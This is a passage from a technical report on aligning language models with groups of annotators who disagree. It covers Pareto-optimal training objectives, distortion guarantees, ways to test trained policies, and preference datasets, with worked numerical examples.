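| Q | (0.85, 0.25) | 0.550 | 0.213 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| R | (0.7, 0.32) | 0.510 | 0.224 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| S | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.400 | 0.160 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

P has the highest average, Q has the smallest maximum regret, R has the highest product, and S has the highest minimum. Moving from R to S, the first group loses 0.3 and the second gains only 0.08, but max-min favours S because the second group is the worse-off group under R. All four policies are Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality doesn't determine which objective to use.

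By the weighted-sum theorem, a policy that maximizes the average of the group values is Pareto optimal. The same is true for the product if all group values are positive, because raising one value without lowering another then raises the product. If some group gets zero under every policy, the product is always zero and can't be used to choose between policies.

Max-min guarantees only weak Pareto optimality. It never chooses a policy if another is strictly better for every group, because the better policy would have a higher minimum. But it ranks group values of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) equally, although the second pair dominates the first. Min-max regret has the same weakness. If each group can get at most 1, both pairs have a maximum regret of 0.5.

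The leximin rule breaks such ties by comparing the lowest values first, then the second-lowest, and so on, so it ranks (0.5, 0.9) higher. A leximin-optimal policy is always Pareto optimal. If another policy dominated it, that policy's values, sorted from lowest to highest, would be at least as high in every position and higher in at least one, so leximin would have ranked that policy higher.

A developer can also approach max-min gradually. Zhong and colleagues describe a family of objectives that raise each group's value to the power α, average the results, and raise that average to the power 1/α. Setting α to 1 gives the average, the limit at 0 gives the geometric mean (which ranks policies as the product does), and the limit at minus infinity gives the minimum. If all group values are positive, maximizing the objective with any finite α up to 1 gives a Pareto-optimal policy. With α = −10,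 for instance, group values of (0.5, 0.5) score 0.50 and (0.5, 0.9) score 0.54.

The usual KL penalty also removes the ties. Only one policy maximises the lowest group value minus the penalty, by the same argument as for a single group. That policy is Pareto optimal in penalised values, though not always in reward alone.

Worst-case training has a related problem in models that take preference weights as an input. According to *Which Preferences to Train On?*, such a model can have the best possible worst-case result across all weights without being Pareto optimal at every weight.

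### The zero point

The product of the group values depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. The product is 0.25 for (0.5, 0.5) and 0.2 for (1, 0.2), so the Nash objective ranks the first pair higher. Adding 1 to every value changes the products to 2.25 and 2.4, which reverses the ranking. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the data can't determine which zero is right.

Adding a constant to only one group's rewards can change which policy max-min prefers. It prefers rewards of (0.5, 0.5) for the two groups to (1, 0.2), but adding 1 to the second group's rewards gives (0.5, 1.5) and (1, 1.2), and max-min then prefers the second pair. The objectives also differ in whether they depend on the unit of reward.

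| Objective | Adding a constant to one group's rewards | Multiplying one group's rewards by a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Average | No effect | Can change the choice |
| Product | Can change the choice | No effect |
| Lowest value | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |
| Largest regret | No effect | Can change the choice |

One remedy is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the groups' gains over a fallback, such as the starting model. Any constant added to a group's scores cancels out when the gain is calculated. But the choice of fallback can change which policy is chosen. With a fallback of (0, 0), the solution favours (0.5, 0.5), as before. With a fallback of (0.4, 0.1), the product is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for (0.5, 0.5) and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for (1, 0.2), so the solution favours (1, 0.2).

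### A guarantee from a limited number of comparisons

In practice, developers have to estimate the group values from a finite dataset. Zhong and colleagues show how close to Pareto optimal the resulting policy is when every comparison is labeled with the group that made it. They assume that group m's reward for an answer with features x is θ_m · x + C₀, where C₀ is the same for every group and large enough to keep all rewards positive. Each group has its own weights θ_m, but these are all combinations of a few shared directions.

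Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit the shared directions and each group's weights together, using everyone's comparisons.
2. Around each group's estimated weights, mark out a confidence set of other weights that the data don't rule out.
3. Score each policy by the lowest geometric mean of group values that any weights in the confidence sets would give it.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

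The third step is deliberately pessimistic because the algorithm might otherwise choose a policy whose apparent value depends on features that the comparisons hardly covered.

The guarantee concerns τ-approximate Pareto efficiency. A policy has this property if no other deterministic policy gives every group at least as much and some group at least 1 + τ times as much. With τ = 0.1, a policy worth 2 and 3 to two groups fails if another is worth 2 and 3.3. Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their policy is τ-approximately efficient for some

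τ ≲ C* M √[(r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n].

- M is the number of groups, and n is the number of comparisons from each.
- d is the number of features, and r is the number of shared directions.
- C* measures coverage. It is large if the best policy's answers have features that some group's comparisons rarely covered.
- The symbol ≲ hides a constant factor.

Quadrupling the number of comparisons therefore halves the bound. The factor M appears because a geometric mean changes little when only one group gains. With 24 groups, a 10% gain for one group raises the mean by only 0.4%, so a policy can be close to the best mean even if one group could still gain a lot.

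The bound is more useful for showing the rate of improvement than for judging any particular policy. In the simulation described below, M and d are both 24 and r is 3. With δ = 0.05 and 3,000 comparisons per group, the formula gives 2.9 before multiplying by C* and the hidden constant. Unless those are small, the theorem doesn't rule out another policy that almost quadruples one group's value without lowering any other group's. Since τ is a proportion, it also depends on C₀. A gain from 1 to 2 is 100%, but if C₀ adds 8.5 to both values, as in the simulation, the gain is under 11%.

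The simulation has three prompts, nine answers and 24 groups in three clusters, each with its own favourite answers. Half of the groups supply twice as many comparisons as the others. Zhong and colleagues compared their algorithm with fitting each group separately, pooling with equal weight on every comparison, and pooling with equal weight on every group. They repeated each setting 100 times, with between 150 and 3,000 comparisons from the groups that supplied fewer.

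Their algorithm came closest to the best geometric mean at every sample size. Fitting groups separately improved with more data but remained less accurate. The error in the estimated weights fell from 0.622 at 150 comparisons to 0.225 at 3,000 with separate fitting, and from 0.399 to 0.119 with joint fitting. Both pooled methods stayed well short of the best geometric mean however much data they had. Weighting the groups equally didn't close the gap, so unequal sample sizes can't fully explain it. The pooled model lacks information about which preferences belong together.

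This is a favourable test, because the rewards have exactly the shared structure the algorithm assumes. Zhong and colleagues could also score all 729 deterministic policies, which would be impossible for a language model. The result requires known group labels, so it doesn't apply directly to hidden groups. It also compares only deterministic policies, so a random mixture could still be better for every group, as in the earlier example where B is worth 0.4.

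### Preferences with cycles

Some people's choices don't fit any reward function, as when someone prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. For such cases, Zhong and colleagues use the von Neumann winner, a random mixture of answers that people prefer at least half the time against any other mixture, counting each tie as half a win. Halpern and colleagues trace the same idea to voting theory, where it is called a "maximal lottery".

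The method again needs group labels. For each pair of answers, it computes each group's margin, the share of comparisons that one answer wins minus the share it loses. It averages the margins across groups, lowers them to allow for uncertainty, and solves a linear program to find the mixture with the best worst-case margin. With enough data, no other mixture beats the result by more than a margin ε, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

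A second theorem limits the probability that the policy gives to Pareto-dominated answers. It assumes that each group's preferences are transitive, meaning that if a group likes a at least as much as b, then a also does at least as well as b against every other answer. If every group likes a at least as much as b and some group strictly prefers a, the policy gives b a probability of at most √(ε/g), where g is the average margin of a over b. With ε = 0.01, this limit is 10% when everyone always prefers a (g = 1), but 50% when g is 0.04.

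The theorem fails if the groups' preferences aren't transitive. If everyone prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, the von Neumann winner gives each answer a probability of one third, so it sometimes chooses b even though everyone prefers a. The majority's preferences can form a cycle even when each group's preferences are transitive, and the theorem still applies in that case.

Even when it applies, the theorem rules out only single answers that are worse for everyone. In the earlier four-answer example, always answering B is a von Neumann winner, since no answer beats it. But a coin toss between A and C gives both groups a higher expected value, so always answering B is not Pareto optimal in group values.

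### Max-min training for hidden groups

If the groups are hidden, one comparison per annotator is not enough to optimize the max-min or Nash objective. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one answer worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. The first answer scores higher on both objectives, but each answer wins half the comparisons.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presented an early method for hidden groups. It uses expectation–maximisation to sort annotators into groups and fit a reward model to each group, then trains a policy to maximise the lowest group value minus the usual KL penalty.

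Chakraborty and colleagues motivated max-min training, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off group, with what they call an impossibility result for training on a single reward. A model trained on pooled data learns the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by group size. As an example not taken from their paper, suppose 80% of annotators pick a over b 90% of the time and the other 20% pick it 10% of the time. The pooled probability is 0.74, which differs from the majority's by 0.16 and from the minority's by 0.64. With two groups, the pooled probability differs from a group's own by (1 − s) times the difference between the groups, where s is that group's share of annotators.

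The theorem extends this to the trained policy. The value a group gets from the pooled policy is lower than the value it would get from its own optimal policy by at least a constant times ε(1 − s). With two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities. Small, distinctive groups therefore have the largest guaranteed loss.

When groups disagree, no single policy can be optimal for all of them, and even the max-min policy gives some groups less than their own optimal policies would. The theorem shows that the pooled policy isn't group-optimal for such a group, but not that another policy would serve one group better without harming another.

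In an experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, most simulated annotators wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted concise ones. Training on a single reward produced very positive reviews but did not satisfy the minority's preference for concise ones. Chakraborty and colleagues report that max-min training satisfied the groups' preferences better, both in this experiment and in one with a 7-billion-parameter model.

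Max-min training works less well when the minority is small. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film-review experiment with minority shares from 1% to 20%. The minority's scores got worse as its share fell, and the two groups came close to parity only at a share of about 20%. This is one experiment with two groups, so 20% is not a general threshold. The scores probably fell because the minority's reward model learns only from the minority's comparisons, and a small minority provides few of them. Max-min training may then give priority to the right group but optimise a poor estimate of what that group wants.

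SharedRep-RLHF learns a set of shared traits from all annotators' comparisons and describes each group by how much weight it puts on each trait. Mukherjee and colleagues report win rates up to 20% higher than with max-min training on separate reward models, in tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue. Their analysis assumes that the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to. When the groups are hidden, they suggest using the clustering step of MaxMin-RLHF, but small groups are harder to find by clustering.

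They also prove that the estimation error for every group shrinks with the square root of the whole dataset's size, rather than the size of the group's own data. For a group that supplies 5% of the comparisons, this would make the error about 4.5 times smaller than if it depended on the group's data alone. The result looks too optimistic for very small groups, because the weight a group puts on the shared traits can be estimated only from its own comparisons, even though other people's comparisons can help identify the traits themselves. The bound from Zhong and colleagues for a similar model includes a term, r²/n, that shrinks only with more comparisons from each group.

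### Minimising the largest regret

Chidambaram and colleagues use min-max regret to combine the policies that EM-DPO trains for its estimated groups. They need no separate reward models, because the formula behind direct preference optimisation gives each group's rewards from that group's policy, up to a constant that cancels out in the regret.

The algorithm gives every group the same weight at first and then repeats three steps:

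1. Weight each annotator by the weights of the groups they probably belong to.
2. Train the combined policy briefly on everyone's comparisons with these weights.
3. Calculate each group's regret, and raise the weights of the groups with the most.

The table shows the regrets on the two datasets from the earlier tests of EM-DPO, one with simulated poll respondents from four countries and the other with simulated personalities. "Even mixture" means choosing one of the groups' policies at random for each answer.

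| Dataset | Method | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion polls | Min-max regret | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 |
| Opinion polls | One policy for everyone | 0.78 | 0 | 3.18 | 0 |
| Opinion polls | Even mixture | 2.84 | 2.61 | 3.54 | 0 |
| Personalities | Min-max regret | 0 | 3.44 | 0 | 1.74 |
| Personalities | One policy for everyone | 0 | 4.14 | 0 | 1.46 |
| Personalities | Even mixture | 5.98 | 6.26 | 4.44 | 4.80 |

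The method reduced the largest regret by 46% on the polls and 17% on the personalities, compared with training one policy for everyone. On the polls, it did at least as well for every group and better for two. On the personalities, it did better for the second group but worse for the fourth, so neither policy dominates the other.

The comparison on the polls doesn't prove dominance. Chidambaram and colleagues count negative regret as zero, so two groups with zero regret could still have different values. They also measure regret for the groups that EM-DPO estimated. The personality data came from three simulated personalities, but the results list four groups, so a low regret in the table doesn't guarantee that each of the three did well.

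### Distortion

Even the average is hard to maximise, because comparisons don't show how strongly people feel. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a method's distortion. This is the highest average reward any policy could achieve divided by the average reward of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. They make the same assumptions as the earlier limits on the Borda winner's average reward, where a larger η means more consistent choices.

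Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lowest distortion possible with one comparison per person, the earlier limit of about η/2. The method treats training as a game between two policies. Among the policies allowed by a limit on KL divergence, it looks for a von Neumann winner, meaning one that no other beats on average. It doesn't maximise a product, despite its name.

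The proof needs only one inequality. Let f(x) = 2/(1 + exp(−ηx)) − 1, which is the probability that a person chooses an answer minus the probability that they reject it, when its reward is higher by x. For any two rewards u and v between 0 and 1,

f(u − v) ≤ (η/2)u − f(1)v.

Let u be a person's reward from an answer by the learned policy, and v their reward from an answer by the policy with the highest average reward. When we average over people and answers, the left side is at least zero, because no allowed policy beats the learned one. The right side becomes (η/2)W − f(1)W*, where W is the learned policy's average reward and W* is the highest possible average reward. So W*/W is at most η/(2f(1)).

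This limit is 1.08 for η = 1, 2.53 for η = 5 and 10 for η = 20. The guarantee gets weaker as people choose more consistently, because the frequency of their mistakes shows how strongly they prefer one option to another.

The usual method, training on a pooled reward model, can do much worse under a limit on KL divergence. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion can grow exponentially with η, and has no upper limit if the two answers in a comparison aren't sampled independently.

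Low distortion doesn't imply Pareto optimality. If the ratio is 2, another policy might double every group's value. Low distortion also doesn't protect small groups. A policy worth 1 to 95% of people and 0 to the rest has an average of 0.95, so the ratio is at most about 1.05.

### Guarantees for each group

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extended the result to many groups at once. The developer lists the groups in advance, and they may overlap, as age groups and professions do. As the data grow, each group's average reward comes within the same factor, η/(2f(1)), of what the best fixed mixture of answers for that group would give.

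Each person in the training data needs to make only one comparison, but the developer must know which of the listed groups that person belongs to. The system also needs each user's group, because it gives different users different mixtures. Brodkey and colleagues suggest that services with user accounts could get this information from settings or stored memory.

If the groups didn't overlap, a developer could simply run Nash learning separately on each. With overlapping groups, treating every combination of memberships separately could require up to 2^K training problems for K groups. The new algorithm, GLHF, instead keeps one mixture of answers and one weight per group. For each person in training, it does the following:

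1. Combine the mixtures of all the groups the person belongs to, according to their weights.
2. Ask the person to compare two answers.
3. Update the mixtures and weights of those groups, favouring answers and mixtures that did well in the comparison.

The final policy averages the combined mixtures from all rounds. The error bound depends on the number of groups only through a logarithm, but the error for any one group shrinks with the square root of the number of its members in the data. Reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1% of users as for the whole population therefore takes a dataset about 100 times as large.

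The guarantee is stronger for groups whose members agree. If they share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1. The choice of groups therefore matters, because grouping annotators by a category that barely predicts their preferences gives only the general bound.

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with six overlapping groups based on traits such as age and coffee expertise. They simulated one comparison per person in the training data and used other people's ratings to measure the results. On average, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Choosing each coffee equally often, without training, gave 1.12. Training for the whole population raised the overall average but made several groups worse off.

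In a second test, a language model played 16 personas and rated six answers to a question about why the sky is blue. The worst group's distortion was 1.07 with GLHF, 1.36 with Nash learning and 1.74 with an even choice among the answers. The tests are exploratory, and the researchers chose the coffee groups partly by looking at some of the ratings. The results are much better than the theory guarantees. With the coffee study's settings and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem allows a rival mixture to beat the learned policy by about 0.85 in the population as a whole, where the largest possible margin is 1.

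Conditioning a policy on group membership also changes the Pareto frontier. In the example of the A-first and C-first groups, if B is worth 0.5 to each group, no policy that treats everyone alike can give both groups more than 0.5. A policy conditioned on group membership can answer A to the A-first group and C to the C-first group, which gives both groups 1 and dominates every policy on the old frontier.

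Hidden groups do not get this benefit. If the developer's list combines the A-first and C-first groups into one category, always answering A gives that category an average of 0.5. No fixed mixture gives a higher average, so the distortion is 1, even though half of the category's members get nothing.

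## Testing a trained policy for Pareto optimality

Even if a training objective guarantees Pareto optimality in theory, training only approximates the objective and often relies on estimated rewards, so a developer has to test the finished policy. Without group labels, a test can disprove Pareto optimality but not prove it. With an estimated reward function for each group, a linear program can determine whether the policy is Pareto optimal over a given list of possible answers, provided the estimates are accurate.

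### Unanimous comparisons

The simplest test needs several labels per pair but no information about who made them. The developer takes the pairs on which all annotators agreed and counts how often the policy gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. For a reward model, the developer compares scores instead of probabilities.

If every group prefers a to b, moving probability from b to a raises every group's value, so a policy that ever answers b isn't Pareto optimal. The usual KL penalty leaves a little probability on b, so it is also useful to measure how often the policy answers b when annotators unanimously preferred a.

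A policy can pass this test without being Pareto optimal. If B is worth 0.4 to both groups, a policy that always answers B contradicts no unanimous preference, although a coin toss between A and C dominates it. The test can also miss contradictions because it checks a limited number of pairs. If a policy has no contradictions on 300 randomly chosen pairs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its contradiction rate is still about 1%.

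Annotators can agree unanimously on a pair even when the population they were drawn from does not. Suppose 10% of the population prefers b to a and everyone else prefers a (own example). Five randomly chosen annotators include nobody from the minority with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59. With twenty annotators, the probability is 0.12, and 29 are needed to bring it below 0.05. If the population is unanimous on half of all pairs and has a minority of this size on the other half, 37% of the pairs on which five annotators agree have a dissenting minority. With twenty annotators, the figure is 11%.

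These calculations assume that the developer samples annotators from the whole population. In MultiPref, experts and crowd workers were sometimes each unanimous but preferred opposite answers. Jha treats the 9.2% rate of such reversals as a minimum because the pairs left out of that count are harder. But both groups ranked the tested models in the same order, so a developer who looked only at a leaderboard would have missed the disagreement.

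Careless answers cause the opposite problem. If everyone prefers a but each annotator chooses it only 80% of the time, five annotators all choose a on 33% of such pairs, and twenty do so on 1%. Adding annotators makes minorities easier to detect but leaves few unanimous pairs to test. The developer could tolerate some dissent, but a pair on which everyone's preferences agree would then average 4 dissenting labels out of 20, and a pair with a 10% minority would average 5.2, so the two would be hard to tell apart. Repeating questions helps identify careless answers. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for annotators who had rated the same response twice and found 44 cases in which the two ratings differed by 15 to 90 points. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the number doesn't show how common the problem is.

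If annotators are reliable, the developer can stop collecting labels for a pair at the first disagreement and use the remaining labels on pairs where annotators have all agreed so far. When people are evenly divided on a pair, the first disagreement appears after three labels on average.

### Searching for a dominating policy

With a reward function for each group, the developer can search directly for a policy that dominates the trained one. For a single prompt, let r_m(y) be the reward of answer y to group m, and let V_m(π) be the trained policy's value to that group. The search is a linear program over the answer probabilities p(y) of a rival policy and the gain t_m of each group:

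maximise t₁ + … + t_M

subject to Σ_y p(y) r_m(y) = V_m(π) + t_m for every group m,

Σ_y p(y) = 1, and every p(y) and t_m at least zero.

The constraints ensure that no group loses. If the maximum is zero, no policy dominates π. If it is positive, the solution dominates π and is itself Pareto optimal, because any policy that dominated it would have a larger total gain.

Take the three-answer example with B worth 0.4 to both groups, and suppose the trained policy always answers B. Its value is 0.4 to each group, so the constraints are

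p(A) + 0.4p(B) = 0.4 + t₁,

p(C) + 0.4p(B) = 0.4 + t₂.

Adding these and using p(A) + p(C) = 1 − p(B) gives t₁ + t₂ = 0.2 − 0.2p(B). The total gain is largest, at 0.2, when the rival never answers B. Neither group may lose, so every mixture of A and C that gives each answer a probability of at least 0.4 is a solution. Choosing A and C with equal probability gives each group a gain of 0.1, while answering A 60% of the time and C 40% gives the A-first group the whole gain of 0.2.

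A developer can confirm that a policy is Pareto optimal by finding positive weights under which it maximises the weighted sum of group values. These weights are a certificate that anyone can check quickly. For one prompt, the check is to compute each answer's weighted reward and confirm that the policy uses only the highest-scoring answers. With equal weights, A and C score 0.5 and B scores 0.4, which certifies the coin toss between A and C. No weights certify always answering B, because A or C always scores higher. When the list of answers is finite, every policy has either a certificate or a policy that dominates it, but never both.

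Group values are averages over prompts, so the same weights have to work for every prompt. In the earlier example of cooks and gardeners, a brief cooking answer has the highest weighted reward only if cooks have at most 1/11 of the weight, and a brief gardening answer only if cooks have at least 10/11. Each brief answer therefore passes when tested alone, but no single set of weights works for both. A policy that gives detailed answers to both prompts passes with equal weights.

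The linear program extends to many prompts by giving each prompt its own answer probabilities. With 1,000 prompts and 20 candidate answers to each, it has 20,000 probabilities, which standard software can handle. But a language model can give far more than 20 answers to a prompt. If the program finds a dominating policy among the candidates, the trained policy isn't Pareto optimal. Finding none shows only that the trained policy is Pareto optimal among the candidates, because there can be a better answer that nobody sampled. The size of the largest possible gain is more informative than a yes or no, since almost any trained policy will fall slightly short of the frontier.

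### Errors in the estimated rewards

Errors in the estimated rewards can make a policy look dominated when it isn't. Suppose B is really worth 0.52 to both groups, but the developer estimates 0.47. The coin toss, worth 0.50 to each group, then seems to give each group 0.03 more than B, when it actually gives 0.02 less. If B is really worth 0.47 and the developer estimates 0.52, the error hides the fact that the coin toss dominates B.

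When every estimated reward is within e of the truth, the estimated difference between two policies can be wrong by up to 2e. A rival is certain to be better for every group only if each group's estimated gain exceeds 2e. With B estimated at 0.4, the coin toss gives each group an estimated gain of 0.1, so it is certain to be better for every group if the errors are below 0.05. Noisy estimates cannot confirm that a group's value is exactly unchanged, so in practice a developer can only establish that a rival is better for every group, which is a test of weak Pareto optimality.

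The search makes false dominance more likely because it favours answers whose rewards the developer has overestimated. Suppose twenty alternatives are exactly as good as the current answer for two groups, and the estimate of each alternative's reward for each group is equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others (own example). Each alternative then has a one in four chance of looking better for both groups, so the chance that at least one does is 99.7% (1 − 0.75²⁰). The developer can correct for this by searching with one part of the data and re-estimating the gains with another.

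Errors are more likely to hide dominance when there are many groups. If a rival is slightly better for ten groups and the developer has an independent 80% chance of getting each group's preference right, the rival looks better for all ten only 11% of the time.

The choice of reward measure can also change the result. In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on several objectives at once and scored it with reward models and with a second language model as judge. The table compares their method with the single-objective baseline that scored highest on helpfulness.

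| | Helpfulness (reward model) | Harmlessness (reward model) | Helpfulness (judge) | Harmlessness (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one objective | 1.91 | −1.23 | 5.79 | 8.47 |
| Tan and colleagues' method | 1.93 | 0.18 | 5.71 | 9.28 |

The new method dominates the baseline on the reward models' scores but not on the judge's scores, where the baseline is slightly more helpful. Both differences in helpfulness are tiny. The judge scored 500 responses, which leaves an uncertainty of about 0.09 in each average, so we can't tell from these data which policy is more helpful. The large difference in harmlessness is much more reliable.

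### Measures for a set of policies

Methods such as POPL and EM-DPO produce several policies, and researchers usually judge the whole set. A common measure is hypervolume. With two groups, this is the area covered by the pairs of group values that some policy in the set matches or exceeds for both groups, counting only pairs above a chosen reference point. Replacing a policy with one that dominates it never reduces the hypervolume.

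Two other measures, calculated separately for each group, are the value of the best policy in the set for that group and the group's regret. In an example made up for this report, one set has two specialist policies with group values of (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9), and the other has a single compromise policy with values of (0.6, 0.6). The highest value any policy could give either group is 1.

| Measure | Two specialists | One compromise |
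|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Hypervolume from (−1, −1) | 3.12 | 2.56 |
| Best value available to each group | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Regret if each group gets its best policy | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Largest regret if one policy serves everyone | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Moving the reference point reverses the ranking by hypervolume, because extreme policies add more hypervolume when the reference point is lower. Tan and colleagues set their reference point at the worst scores observed in their experiments, so adding one very bad policy to the comparison could change which method ranks first. The last two rows show that which set is better also depends on whether the developer can give each group its own policy.

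A developer who uses the same comparisons to choose a policy and to evaluate it can overestimate the best value available to a group. Suppose 100 policies each agree with a group on 70% of comparisons, and the developer tests them on 50 comparisons. If their errors are independent, the highest-scoring policy will appear to agree with the group about 86% of the time. A developer who picks policies using a few of each group's comparisons, as Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues did, therefore needs separate data for the final evaluation.

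### A simulated society with a known frontier

A simulation can show how close a good set of policies comes to the frontier, because the experimenters know the true rewards. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, sorted simulated users into clusters and learned a policy for each. Their method, SVSL-P, assumes that users share an understanding of values such as safety but give them different weights. It alternates between three steps:

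1. Ask some users to compare pieces of behaviour, both overall and by each value separately.
2. Assign each user to the cluster whose weights best predict that user's choices, then update the weights and the reward function for each value.
3. Train a policy that can adapt to any weights, and use each cluster's weights to get its policy.

In one task, firefighters had to balance professional practice against saving lives at all costs. The 15 simulated users had five sets of weights among them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first found a reference frontier by training a standard algorithm on the true rewards. They then compared SVSL-P with PbMORL, an earlier method that learns from comparisons but doesn't look for clusters.

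| | Reference frontier | SVSL-P | PbMORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume of the cluster policies | 40.52 | 38.83 | 31.39 |
| Maximum utility loss | 0 | 0.17 | 1.24 |
| Cluster policies on the frontier | 100% | 47.1% | 40.8% |

Maximum utility loss is the largest gap in utility, across all weights, between the best policy on the reference frontier and the best policy in the learned set. SVSL-P reached 96% of the reference hypervolume, and its losses were small compared with the scores of policies near the frontier, which ranged from about 4 to 7.5 on each value. The learned set can therefore fairly be called approximately Pareto optimal, although fewer than half of its cluster policies were on the frontier.

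The frontier in this experiment is over the two values, not over the groups of users. But every user gives both values a positive weight, so a policy that is worse on one value and no better on the other is worse for every user.

### Better than the other methods

Nobody knows the true frontier for a language model, so Tan and colleagues built a substitute by pooling the results of all the methods they compared and keeping those that no other result dominated. They then calculated each method's inverted generational distance, which is the average distance from each point on the substitute frontier to the nearest point the method achieved, so lower values are better.

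A method can score perfectly on this measure and still be far from Pareto optimal. Suppose one method gives two groups (0.5, 0.5), another gives (0.4, 0.4), and a policy that nobody has trained would give (0.8, 0.8). The substitute frontier contains only (0.5, 0.5), so the first method's distance from it is zero, even though the method is 0.42 away from (0.8, 0.8).

Hypervolume has the same limitation. On one dataset, Tan and colleagues' method had a hypervolume about 32% higher than that of RiC, a baseline that puts the desired rewards in the prompt. This is good evidence that the method finds better trade-offs than the baseline, but all the methods could be well below the frontier. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify whether training has reached the frontier.

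However, comparing methods can prove that a policy isn't Pareto optimal, by showing that another method's policy is reliably better for every group.

### Datasets that record who made each comparison

Testing real policies requires data about real annotators. Unanimity tests need many people to label the same pair, and finding groups requires many comparisons from each person. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compares its dataset, Community Alignment, with PRISM and the public release of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

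| | Anthropic | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Separate records for each annotator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to a pseudonymous identifier and a detailed profile of the participant. PRISM is therefore useful for studying individuals, but it can't be used to test for unanimity because each participant wrote their own prompts. Community Alignment can be used for both purposes, although a random sample of ten annotators would still include no one from a 10% minority 35% of the time.

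The choice of answers shown to annotators matters as much as the number of annotators. People can't disagree about spiritual and secular advice on grief if every answer they see is secular. Community Alignment tested 21 language models and found that, in 60–80% of cases, a model's four answers included none that reflected traditional values, or none that put economic and physical security first. Asking a model for four answers with "diverse values" raised the average share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and Community Alignment used this approach to build its dataset. If the test compares only similar answers, a policy could pass even if everyone would prefer an answer that wasn't included.

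### Have researchers found lasting groups?

Annotators in the Community Alignment data clearly disagree. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) analyses 2,387 of them and estimates that following one chosen at random would produce 26.0% less welfare than the best policy. By contrast, people in the paper's data on kidney allocation and food donation mostly agree about which option is better but differ in how strongly they prefer it.

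But disagreement doesn't imply distinct groups. Before collecting Community Alignment, the same researchers asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers written to express different values. People's average choices varied widely within each country, but they formed a single peak around the balanced answers instead of separate clusters. Each average came from at most about 14 choices across two dimensions of values, so noise could have blurred groups that were close together. The result still fits a continuous range of preferences better than a few sharply opposed groups.

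Even when a method finds clusters, their number can depend on the model. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026) applied two methods to people's film preferences. One found two clear clusters, and the other left the number ambiguous. When the second method used two clusters, both methods gave the correct order an average probability of about 0.68 on preferences not used to fit them, so good predictions don't prove that the clusters are real.

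One direct way to test whether people's differences last is to go back to the same people. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 530 PRISM participants again after two years. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. One model was trained on everyone's pooled PRISM data, and another also learned a separate set of parameters for each participant. People preferred both to an ordinary model, but the personalised model was only marginally better than the pooled one.

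If participants had strong, lasting differences that the data captured, the personalised model should have won more clearly. But a typical participant had provided only 19 comparisons, perhaps too few to learn from, and the original answers may have been too similar to reveal much about participants' preferences. Kirk and colleagues also point out that people with different preferences tend to ask different questions, so a pooled model can adapt to them through the prompt. The result is weak evidence against lasting groups and stronger evidence that current data and methods don't capture them well.

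Demographic labels don't seem to be a good substitute for shared preferences. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) divides annotators into three clusters by how they labelled tweets as sexist or not. Cluster membership had no significant association with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. It also cites earlier work in which demographics explained only about 8% of the variation in such labels. However, the annotators were judging tweets rather than choosing between AI answers, and a test on about 350 people could miss a modest association. In *PRISM-X*, one version of a model received participants' demographics in its prompt, and another also received a summary of their earlier preferences. Both performed about equally well, but worse than the fine-tuned models.

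### Whose comparisons to collect

If existing data can't support a test, the developer has to collect more and, with a limited budget, choose which annotators to ask. One approach is to balance annotators by demographics. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses PRISM to compare training on all raters with training on raters selected by sortition, a lottery designed to produce a representative panel. But if demographics predict preferences poorly, a panel that matches the population in age and gender may still not match it in preferences.

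Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, choose comparisons by whom the answers would help. A language model first predicts each person's choices from a written profile. The developer can then replace some predictions with real answers. Their method, WAPA, estimates the error in each prediction by comparing it with the average prediction of several other models. If the first model gives a choice a probability of p and the others give it an average of μ, the estimated squared error is

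μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p².

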